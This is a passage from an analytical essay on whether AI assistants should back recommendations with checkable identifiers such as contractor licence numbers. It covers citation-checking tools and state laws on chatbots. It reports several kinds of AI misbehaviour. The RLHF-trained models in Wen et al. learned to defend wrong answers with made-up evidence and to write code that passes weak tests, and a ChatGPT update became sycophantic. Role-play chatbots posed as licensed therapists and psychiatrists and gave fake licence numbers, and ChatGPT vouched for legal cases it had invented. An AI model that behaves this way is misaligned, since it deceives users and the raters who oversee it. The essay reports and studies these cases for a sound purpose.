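The same problem can arise when an assistant is trained, because the people whose ratings help train it can reward only what they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They used human-style feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

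The training made people more likely to approve of the answers without making the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. Although nobody had told them to mislead anyone, the trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or made-up evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

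Those models were small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants, but similar pressure has since affected a major product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated the flattering answers as better. Neither case involved licence numbers, but both support the concern that the advice people approve of can differ from good advice.

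If raters like to see a licence number, training will produce more licence numbers. Raters who never open the register will reward any number that looks right, and those who confirm only that the number exists will still reward real numbers that cover the wrong kind of work. An assistant could learn to recommend the firm whose record looks most impressive, just as Wen's models learned to write programs that passed the easiest tests.

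Identifiers have one advantage over the evidence in Wen's experiment, where people had to judge an argument or a program under time pressure. A developer can automatically check a licence number against the register and penalise every false one, whether or not it convinced the rater. This removes the reward for inventing numbers, but not for choosing a recommendation because its number will impress. Developers would therefore also need specialists to judge the quality of the recommendation without seeing the identifier.

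### Newcomers and good options without a number

Preferring identifiers also favours whoever already has one. If certification costs a charger maker $10,000 (an invented figure), a company that sells a million chargers pays one cent per charger, while a company that sells a thousand pays $10. The small company's charger may be just as safe. The Department of Energy makes some allowance for this kind of burden by letting manufacturers with annual revenue of up to $8 million apply for an exemption from its portable air conditioner standard if they meet certain other conditions.

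New technology can be at a disadvantage even when its maker has plenty of money. Some newer portable air conditioners slow their compressors in mild weather instead of switching on and off, which usually saves energy. They couldn't slow down under the 2016 test, so it missed the saving. According to the Department of Energy, LG got permission to use a different test in June 2020, but the department didn't add a method for such machines to the general rules until 2023. An assistant that ranked machines strictly by the standard test would have undervalued a better design because it was new.

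According to the same rule, two energy organisations from the north-western United States warned the department that ratings can make portable air conditioners appear more efficient than room air conditioners, which include window units, although the reverse is generally true. Both ratings are called the combined energy efficiency ratio, but they come from different tests. The department replied that people use the two types differently. That may justify separate tests, but it doesn't help a shopper who asks an assistant for the most efficient way to cool a bedroom and gets the portable machine because its number is higher.

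How much quality users lose this way depends on how strongly the assistant prefers identifiers. With the settings in the earlier charger example, a tie-break never lowers the estimated quality of the recommended product by more than two points and a bonus never lowers it by more than six, but a filter has no such limit. For most purchases, a tie-break is therefore much easier to defend than a filter.

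Even as a tie-break, certification can hurt new makers. In a crowded market, dozens of chargers may score within two points of the leader, and if the certified one wins every tie, its uncertified rivals may sell almost nothing through assistants. The user loses very little in each case, but may eventually have fewer small makers to choose from. An assistant could reduce this harm by accepting other outside evidence, such as a published laboratory test, or by also naming the best uncertified option and saying what evidence it lacks.

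### Who is responsible for the check

The remaining objection is that checkable identifiers can shift blame from the developer to the user. A developer that prints a licence number beside each recommendation can later say that the customer had every chance to look it up. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a related pattern the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Here the blame would fall on a homeowner who has never read a licence classification, although the company that built the assistant has engineers, lawyers and automated access to public records.

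Checking several recommendations is also a lot of work. Someone renovating a bathroom might ask for an electrician, a plumber, a tiler, a fan and a heater. At five questions each, that makes 25 checks, and some of them need knowledge that the user turned to the assistant to avoid acquiring. For the portable air conditioner, a full check would have meant finding the weights in a long federal rule. Advice that depends on users checking it would give the least protection to people with little time, poor eyesight or limited English.

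But vague advice doesn't protect these users either, because they can hardly ever prove it false. A printed identifier can make it harder for the developer to escape responsibility, provided that the assistant presents it as its own claim and not as something for the user to check. For instance, the register may show that a licence had expired before the assistant called it current. An assistant that could have searched the register in seconds, but instead tells the homeowner to "verify the licence before hiring", deserves the criticism.

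## The case for leaving the checking to software and institutions

Checking a licence number against a register is clerical work that software does quickly and cheaply. An assistant could query the register before it answers, or a separate tool could check the answer before the user sees it. The homeowner would then get advice that had passed the check. The law could support this by making the company responsible for any false credential its assistant gives.

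The best argument for automation is coverage. Few users will look up a licence number, but software can check every number in every conversation, including for people who couldn't check it themselves. Software is also fast. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a citation checker that took about 11 seconds for ten references. At that speed, the 25 checks for a bathroom renovation would take less than half a minute.

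### How an automated check would work

Suppose an assistant wants to tell the homeowner in Sacramento that a firm called Eastside Electric is licensed to install the dryer circuit. The software could go through five steps:

1. Extract the licence number from the firm's website, and note what the assistant wants to claim: the firm's name, that the licence is current, and that it covers the job.
2. Send the number to CSLB's register and save the reply with the time it arrived.
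3. Compare the name on the record with the firm's name.
4. Compare the licence's status and class with the claim.
5. Show the record beside the recommendation if everything matches, and otherwise withhold the claim.

Software that compares names has to allow for small differences, because firms write their own names inconsistently, but different firms can also have similar names. "Eastside Electric" and "Westside Electric" differ in only two of 17 characters, so they are 88% similar. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers about language models and accepted titles that were at least 85% similar. These two firms' names would pass that threshold. To avoid this kind of false match, İlter also required every longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. A tool for checking contractors could also compare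 addresses.

The software also needs rules about which licence classes cover which jobs. CSLB publishes the definitions, so a developer could write most of the rules once. The B-2 remodeller is an awkward case because the licence class alone doesn't determine whether the firm may do the job. The assistant would have to ask the firm or leave the claim out.

A failed lookup needs particular care. İlter's procedure separates "not found", where every lookup finished and nothing matched, from "not checked", where at least one lookup failed or the entry had too little text to search. For the electrician, the possible results might lead to these responses:

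| Result of the lookup | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Name, status and class all match | Recommend the firm and show the record |
| Licence has expired, or belongs to another firm | Don't call the firm licensed |
| Licence is current but doesn't cover the job | Recommend another firm for this job |
| Register has no such number | Withhold the number and search by business name |
| Register didn't reply | Say that nobody has checked the licence |

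A developer could avoid many of these problems by having the assistant start from the register. It would search for current C-10 contractors, choose among the results, and copy the number from the record instead of writing it from memory. Rao and colleagues propose something similar for links, letting a system cite only pages it has visited.

### Which registers software can query

Scholarly registers are the most open. İlter's software got responses from the DOI system, Crossref, arXiv (a server for research papers) and OpenAlex (a free index of scholarly works). DBLP, an index of computer science papers, blocked its requests, and arXiv's title search stopped responding partway through. Many publishers also block software from their pages. In one of Rao and colleagues' tests, between 6.6% and 17% of links were blocked in this way, depending on the model. When the team opened blocked pages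 in a real browser, 99.7% worked, so a tool that treated a blocked page as missing would nearly always be wrong.

Registers of firms and products vary more in how easily software can query them. The FCA offers developers an interface for querying the Financial Services Register. UL's database requires an account, which is only a small obstacle for a company. California's lookup for individual electricians is much less suitable, because a search by name requires digits from an identity card, which an assistant shouldn't be collecting. Leaving the checking to software therefore also means asking regulators to build registers that software can read, with some limit on the personal details they reveal.

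### What a simple check did for broken links

Rao and colleagues measured how much a lookup can help, using links instead of licences. They collected 53,090 links from ten systems that had answered 100 research questions, and 168,021 from three models that had answered experts' questions in 32 fields. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

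All of these systems had web search, yet the ten in the first test invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in its deep research mode, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's deep research system invented 3.5%. The paper calls these figures lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented. GhostCite, a benchmark of scholarly references, reports a range of 14% to 95% for 13 models.

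The team then wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that tests a link and labels it live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Before rounding, the reductions range from about 6-fold to 79-fold, which is large for such a short program. The figures for GPT-5.1 may be slightly too favorable. In the paper's separate count of all the links each model proposed, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's fell into the dead or probably invented categories. The tool also left 10% to 20% of links as unknown, mostly because of paywalls and blocking, although 89% of a sample of 600 were live or merely blocked.

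A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Forty-eight invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. A developer could prevent this by having ordinary code delete every rejected link instead of leaving that to the model. The same would work for licence numbers.

Urlhealth performs only the lookup, though, and doesn't test whether the page is relevant.

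### Checkers make mistakes too

Shi and colleagues' CiteAudit goes further and compares details. It extracts the title, authors, venue and identifier from a reference, looks for a match among references it has already verified, and then searches the web. If that fails, it searches scholarly databases. A language model checks whether the details agree. The system was right about 96.6% of references in a set with planted errors. It was right about 94.9% in a set from real manuscripts, which contained 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones.

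| Checker, on references from real manuscripts | Faulty references it caught | Correct references it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero (a commercial checker) | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% |

The ranking is weak evidence because the same team built the test and the winning system, and newer models have since replaced some of the others. GPT-5.2's error rates are more informative. It wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the artificial set but nearly half of the correct ones from real manuscripts, so a checker that does well on tidy records may fail on the references people actually write.

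İlter's first attempt, in January 2026, extracted many DOIs incorrectly before looking them up. It reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 survey papers led to nothing, and it labelled 154 of them "Broken Links". In 116 of those, the software had included extra text with the DOI. For example, it read 10.1145/3544548.3581340 together with the word "URL" and a web address printed after it, then looked up the whole string. It had cut another 33 DOIs short. When İlter went back to the papers' source files in November, 121 of the 154 matched references that led to the cited work.

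The second audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. The first audit had flagged none of them, and its software had extracted no citations from the papers containing nine of them. Nine of the 13 mixed details of real papers with invented ones, and two of those included the real paper's correct identifier. Even with the improved software, an automatic comparison of authors picked out only two of these mixed references, and İlter had to find the other seven by reading the entries.

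When real errors are this rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose CiteAudit, with its 95.1% detection rate and 5.2% false alarm rate, checked 10,000 references of which 14 were fabricated. It would catch about 13 fabrications but also flag about 515 genuine references, so more than 97% of its warnings would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, since CiteAudit also counts a wrong author or title as a fault, and its false alarm rate may differ on other sets of references.

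Licence numbers should cause fewer false alarms than references, because they are short, contain only digits and belong to one register. But software could still mistake a phone number for a licence number, and a firm could lose work without knowing why. A tool that withholds recommendations should therefore let firms see and correct the result.

### Signed credentials

A cryptographically signed credential would let software check a licence without querying the register each time. CSLB could give each contractor a digital file containing the firm's name, licence number, class and expiry date, and a signature. The board's software would make the signature by reducing the file to a number and transforming that number with a secret key. Anyone could then use the board's public key to confirm that the signature matches the file.

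A example with small numbers shows how RSA, a common signature method, works. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. Suppose the file reduces to the number 4. The board calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. A phone checks it by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the same number it gets from the file. If someone changes "C-7" to "C-10", the file reduces to a different number, say 5, and the signature no longer matches. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

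A language model can invent a plausible licence number but not a valid signature. Signed credentials could also help show that a licence belongs to the person presenting it. A fraudster can copy another firm's file, so the board would include the contractor's public key in each file. The homeowner's phone would then send the contractor's phone a random number to sign, which only the holder of the matching secret key could do. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has published one for such files, called Verifiable Credentials.

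The signature shows only what the board stated when it issued the file. If the board suspends the licence a week later, the signature will still be valid, so the credential must expire quickly or the phone must check an online list of cancelled credentials. The phone also needs the board's genuine public key. Otherwise, a fraudster could invent a licensing board and sign credentials with its key. Signing a document also doesn't change what it establishes, so a signed Form D could mislead investors just as an unsigned one does.

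### Laws on AI systems that claim licences

A company has more reason to run these checks if it is liable for false credentials. A standard argument for making it liable is that it can query a register with far less effort than thousands of users can. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on a narrower problem, AI systems that claim to be licensed professionals. One example is Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI, which is based partly on a false medical licence number (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

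*Assembly Bill No. 489* (California Legislature, 2025) extends existing bans on falsely implying that one holds a health care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI, covering both their advertising and what their systems do. It also forbids implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 4999.9*. The board for each profession enforces it and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that calls itself a nurse in 1,000 conversations could produce at least 1,000 violations.

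How much this changed is debatable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) that earlier law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations posing as medical providers. But staff quoted in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) believed the law already prohibited the same conduct in medicine. The board planned to give such complaints their own tracking code, which should eventually let the board count them.

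Other states have their own versions. The Nevada and Tennessee details below come from Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), and the New York bill's status comes from LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

| Bill | What it targets | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | AI that implies a health care licence | Action by licensing boards | In force since January 2026 |
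| Nevada AB 406 | AI that its provider presents as a therapist or doctor | Up to $15,000 per violation | In force since July 2025 |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, and users can sue | In force since July 2026 |
| New York S7263 | Chatbots that impersonate various licensed professionals | Users could sue for damages | In the Senate Rules Committee since June 2026 |

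Some states restrict the service as well as the claim. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" is a loose term for Tennessee's law, which Moen describes as a single sentence about advertising. California's governor vetoed SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). Moen found no federal statute.

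New York's bill comes closest to general liability because it covers many professions and lets users sue. According to the law firm Dechert, telling users that they are talking to an AI would not protect a company under the bill. Companies often rely on such notices. When Vox asked Character.AI about its psychologist characters for *California’s new plan to stop AI from claiming to be your therapist*, the company pointed to its disclaimers, which Vox noted don't stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person in conversation. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the bill is vague and reaches far beyond impersonation, leaving courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. If that is right, cautious companies might stop answering useful legal and medical questions.

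None of these laws is designed for the homeowner in Sacramento, whose assistant might give a false licence number for somebody other than itself. AB 489 doesn't cover electricians. A law that penalised companies for a wrong licence number but not for calling a firm "highly trusted" would give them a reason to leave the numbers out, and users would get vaguer advice. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by penalising unsupported claims that a firm is "licensed" just as heavily, and by protecting companies that had recently queried the register and shown the result.

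### When the user sees only "verified"

The main objection to automating the checks is that the user ends up trusting the assistant again. A green tick beside Eastside Electric comes from the same system whose advice the homeowner wanted to check, and it may appear even if no lookup took place. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models did not reliably search when told to, and that users couldn't trace the sources of the models' evidence. A developer that earns commissions from contractors would also have a motive to make its checks lenient.

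Defenders of automation can reply that ordinary code, rather than the assistant, could query the register and display the result in a part of the screen that the language model cannot write to. This would prevent the model from showing a tick there when no lookup had taken place, although the user would still depend on the developer. A browser tool from a regulator or consumer group would be more independent, because it could check licence numbers in any company's answers and would gain nothing from approving them.

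Showing the record also helps. İlter recommends that checking tools report their evidence and uncertainty instead of a single pass or fail. For the electrician, the assistant could show the registered name, status, licence class and time of the lookup, so that the homeowner could spot a wrong name or repeat the search on CSLB's page. If CSLB digitally signed its replies, the homeowner's phone could also detect whether the assistant had altered the record.

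A separate checker would still repeat any mistake in the register, and users would have to trust whoever ran it. But its job is narrow enough for outsiders to test. A regulator could give it 1,000 licence numbers, including some that are false, expired or attached to the wrong firm, and count its errors.

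## Can assistants be relied on to give real identifiers?

In 2025 a reporter told a therapist chatbot on Instagram that they were severely depressed, and asked whether it was licensed. The bot came from Meta's AI Studio, which lets users build their own characters. According to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, the bot claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience, and gave a fictitious licence number, LP94372. It said the reporter could verify this with an association of psychology boards or the state licensing board, and offered to guide them through the steps before they talked about the depression. Most of the therapy bots the reporter questioned over several weeks gave similar made-up credentials.

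An assistant's offer to help check a licence number may be more persuasive than the number itself. Among people, such an offer is good evidence of honesty, because an impostor who makes it risks exposure. Suppose half of the self-described therapists on a forum are genuine, and 60% of the genuine ones but only 10% of the impostors invite people to check their licence. The probability that someone who makes the offer is genuine is then 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. If impostors made the offer as often as genuine therapists, the probability would stay at 50%. A chatbot has no career to lose, and it can make the same offer after a false number as after a real one. Users who judge it by the standards they apply to people will therefore trust it too much.

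Accepting the offer might not have settled the matter either. Each US state licenses its own psychologists, and in the exchange 404 Media published, the bot didn't name the state that had supposedly issued its licence. A user who found nothing in one state's register could easily conclude they had picked the wrong state.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

A year later, on 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania used a similar false number as evidence in a lawsuit against Character Technologies. The company runs Character.AI, a site where people talk to characters created by other users. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

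The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression, asked whether he wanted to book an assessment, and indicated that it could assess whether medication might help. It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

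Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users by 17 April 2026. That total doesn't show how many people were involved, or how many of them asked for credentials or believed the answer. The state doesn't need these numbers, because the Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured.

Character.AI prominently labels its characters' output as fiction. The argument for the company is that a user who chooses a character on an entertainment site, under such a label, knows they aren't talking to a doctor. But Emilie answered a direct question about a real state's licence with a specific number, and nothing in the number marked it as fiction. In White's report on the lawsuit for the news site Spotlight PA, Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, said she wasn't convinced that users take in such disclaimers.

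According to Dechert, Pennsylvania asked for a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continues. On 12 October, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to arrange a sale, and that it would close the platform if no bidder would keep it running. Two days later, a group of states including Pennsylvania told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with safety problems, including chatbots that pose as doctors (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) gave the auction date as 1 December. If the platform closes, the courts may never decide whether a chatbot with an invented licence number is practising medicine.

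### Role-play characters and general assistants

White repeated the investigator's test on ten popular companion and role-play chatbots, choosing or creating a doctor character, describing some symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" gave "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

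The Replika bot first said it couldn't give advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Kindroid told White that a character set up as a physician will make up a licence number just as it would make up a patient's history, and that the model "does not, and cannot, query the Pennsylvania medical board's actual registry".

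An invented number is fine in a story, but it becomes a problem when the user takes it for a real one. That seems more likely where the fiction sits among real conversations. The Instagram therapist's messages arrived in the same inbox as those from the reporter's friends and mother. Kindroid's explanation also describes a choice the company made, since a few lines of code could stop any character from giving a medical licence number. Several of the sites' terms of service instead make users responsible for verifying what the bots tell them. Critics of checkable advice worry about this kind of blame-shifting, and here the companies do it without giving users anything real to check.

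These cases are only weak evidence about an assistant that recommends an electrician, because nobody has told that assistant to play a part and it has to give someone else's number instead of its own. It is encouraging that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not pose as doctors, but that result comes from one reporter's conversations. An assistant that makes no false claims about its own credentials can still get an electrician's licence number wrong.

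### Why models produce numbers that lead nowhere

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Its training text includes a great many contractors' web pages, from which it can easily learn that the words "California licence number" come before a short run of digits. But the digits differ from firm to firm, and nothing about a firm called Eastside Electric determines its number, which the board simply assigned. A model can give the right number only if it has memorised it or can look it up, and a small firm's number may have appeared in the training text once or not at all.

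If the model has done neither, the digits are close to a random guess. Suppose licence numbers have seven digits and the register holds 300,000 current licences. A random seven-digit number has a 3% chance of matching some current licence and a one-in-ten-million chance of matching the right one. If the board issues numbers in sequence and has reached 1,100,000, a model that has learned to stay within that range will match a current licence 27% of the time, but almost always someone else's. Better imitation of the format therefore turns some invented identifiers into misattached ones, which are harder to spot.

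The way developers test models may encourage guessing. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the score on average only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. A model would then score higher on average by leaving out a licence number it was unlikely to get right.

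An experiment with academic references shows how far format and fact can separate. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 academic questions and asked for a paragraph with a list of references. The models couldn't search. Software then looked for each reference in two scholarly databases and scored the closest match:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

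Each part was scored from 0 to 1, and a reference counted as real if it scored at least 0.85 overall. A reference with the wrong journal and a year off by one could still pass, with 0.60 for the right title, 0.20 for the right authors and 0.075 (half marks) for the year, a total of 0.875.

By this measure, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references were real, and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. When the team also required references from a recent span of years, typically about five, the figures fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. Yet almost all of the references had dates within the required span, and they still looked like proper references. These are older models. The software also missed some real papers, but correcting for those misses would raise the best result in the study only to about 52%.

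An instruction meant to make assistants favour checkable options, such as "Give a licence number with every recommendation", is also a requirement about form. If a developer gives it to a model that can't open the licence register, the model will produce more licence numbers, and many of them will be false.

### How often models invent references

In *GhostCite*, the largest of these tests of models, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 references from the answers. They looked each one up in scholarly databases and then on the web, and counted it as invented if no title they found was at least 90% similar. They checked a sample of 400 such verdicts by hand and confirmed 392. Just over half of the references were invented.

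| Model | References that were invented |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% |

All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so the ranking is of little use to someone choosing an assistant now. The pattern of errors is more informative because it fits the explanation that models produce references from memory. The models repeatedly cited famous papers correctly, while their invented references tended to change between runs. Only 28% of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year from which the training data could have included little or nothing. If the same pattern holds for licence numbers, a model working from memory will be most accurate for large, long-established firms and least accurate for newly licensed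 contractors.

Xu and colleagues also ran the models with online search switched on and found no consistent improvement. This is surprising, because search should supply the facts that memory lacks. One possible reason is that a model with a search tool may still write its list from memory. Systems built around search, such as BizSage and those that Rao and colleagues tested, have done much better. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but results seem to depend on whether the system copies the identifier from a page it has opened.

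Models were also bad at checking references. Xu and colleagues showed each model 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search available, and the average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

The result may have been so far below chance because the references were unusually hard. They came from the team's study of published papers, where people had verified by hand mainly the references that software had already flagged as suspicious. General-purpose models did better in Shi and colleagues' later comparison of citation checkers, though they still raised many false alarms. In any case, a user who asks "are you sure that number is real?" gets more generated text unless the assistant looks the number up in the register.

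### Invented references in published papers

Laboratory tests don't show how many invented references get past the people who use AI assistants. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

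A reference that can't be found isn't necessarily invented. It may be a report that no database lists, or a title that the software misread. The team therefore measured the share of references that had no match before language models came into wide use, treated it as the normal error rate, and attributed any later excess to AI. If the share rose from 10 per 1,000 in 2022 to 14 per 1,000 in 2025, the method would estimate that four references per 1,000 were invented, but it couldn't show which four of the 14 they were.

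The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Collection | Share of references above the normal error rate | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued through the last months of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers. The method would also be unreliable if authors had begun to cite more obscure sources for some other reason. But the excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if AI were the cause. The team considers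 the total a lower bound because it counted only references whose titles don't exist.

These rates are far lower than GhostCite's, but the two don't conflict, since authors still find most of their references themselves and some delete the bad ones. Most of the increase in invented references came from papers that had a few among many real ones, which makes them hard for a reader to notice. The invented references also tended to credit well-known researchers, whose names could make them look more credible.

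Existing safeguards caught few of the invented references. By August 2025, papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references reached the site. The team then followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review and editing. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and many peer reviewers probably don't either, so these figures mostly show how often invented references get through when people could check them but don't.

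The errors are also starting to damage one of the tools for finding them. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication but already appear in several papers' references. A reader who searches for an invented title may therefore find it. A licensing board's register is much safer in this respect, because a contractor has to apply to be listed. DOIs have similar protection, since a publisher has to register each one. An assistant that prefers checkable options should give more weight to registers whose keepers control what is added.

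### Invented cases in court

A legal citation is an identifier too, because it points to a court decision that others can look up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers suing an airline relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, it said yes and added that reputable legal databases contained it, much as the Instagram therapist later directed a user to the psychology boards. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyers who had submitted them.

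That episode was widely reported, but the problem continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court cases involving AI-invented material, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 500 cases. We can't calculate an error rate from this list, because it includes only inventions that somebody caught and nobody knows how many filings used AI. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a top law firm, had said AI "hallucinations" created errors in a court filing.

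Courts are better placed than most to catch these errors, because opposing lawyers have the databases and training to check citations and a client who benefits if one is false. Nobody has a comparable reason to check the licence number an assistant gives a homeowner in Sacramento.

### Errors that someone can count

This evidence exists only because identifiers are so easy to check, though it looks bad for a policy that relies on them. Pennsylvania needed a single sentence to establish that PS306189 was invalid, but would have struggled to prove that Emilie was not a caring or experienced psychiatrist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose to study references because a cited work either exists or doesn't. They point out that no comparable index exists for factual claims in a policy memo or a clinical note, where they expect the same kind of error to be more common and harder to detect.

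Comparisons between assistants should allow for the fact that bad advice is easier to detect when it includes identifiers. Suppose two assistants each recommend 1,000 electricians, 50 of them unlicensed. One gives a licence number every time, and an auditor with access to the register finds all 50 bad recommendations in an afternoon. The other calls every firm "trusted and experienced", so the auditor has to work out from common business names which firm it meant, gives up on many and confirms only 20. The second assistant would look more than twice as reliable, although its advice was equally bad.

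False identifiers can be counted, but that doesn't protect the people who receive them. Emilie had tens of thousands of interactions before the state made its complaint. A licence number may also reassure someone who would have been wary of a vague claim, so an invented identifier is probably worse than none for users who never check.

The identifiers' reliability therefore depends mostly on where the assistant gets them. The evidence is strongly against relying on even a good model's recall, because it is least likely to give correct numbers for small and new firms that the user can't easily judge in other ways. Copying each number from the register, or checking it there first, should prevent most of these errors. The assistant must also be free to recommend an electrician without a number and say that it couldn't find the number, because otherwise a preference for checkable options will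 reward it for making numbers up.

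## Do real identifiers belong to the things they are attached to?

A paper accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cites a nonexistent article called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", attributed to Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani and three others. EFL is a real method, but other researchers published it in 2021. The citation's arXiv number is also real, but it belongs to a survey of prompting methods by Pengfei Liu and colleagues, which has a different title and none of the same authors. A reviewer who clicked the link would have seen a genuine paper on a related subject and could easily have moved on.

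A user who looks up a real identifier attached to the wrong thing finds a match, so they may end up more confident in a false claim than if they had never checked. Looking up an invented identifier would at least return no result, which would give a careful user reason to doubt the claim.

### Identifier hijacking in research papers

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) calls this failure "identifier hijacking". A language model can do it by accident, though the term suggests intent. arXiv numbers its papers in sequence within each month, so nearly any invented number in the right range belongs to a real paper.

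Ansari worked from a list compiled by GPTZero, the company behind one of the citation checkers that Shi and colleagues tested. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 papers, and its staff confirmed 100 citations, spread over 53 papers, as probable inventions. Ansari gave each citation a main type of failure and a secondary one:

| Type of failure | Main | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication (nothing matches a real work) | 66 | 1 |
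| Partial corruption (real and false details mixed) | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking (a working identifier for another work) | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder (unfilled text such as "Firstname Lastname") | 2 | 4 |
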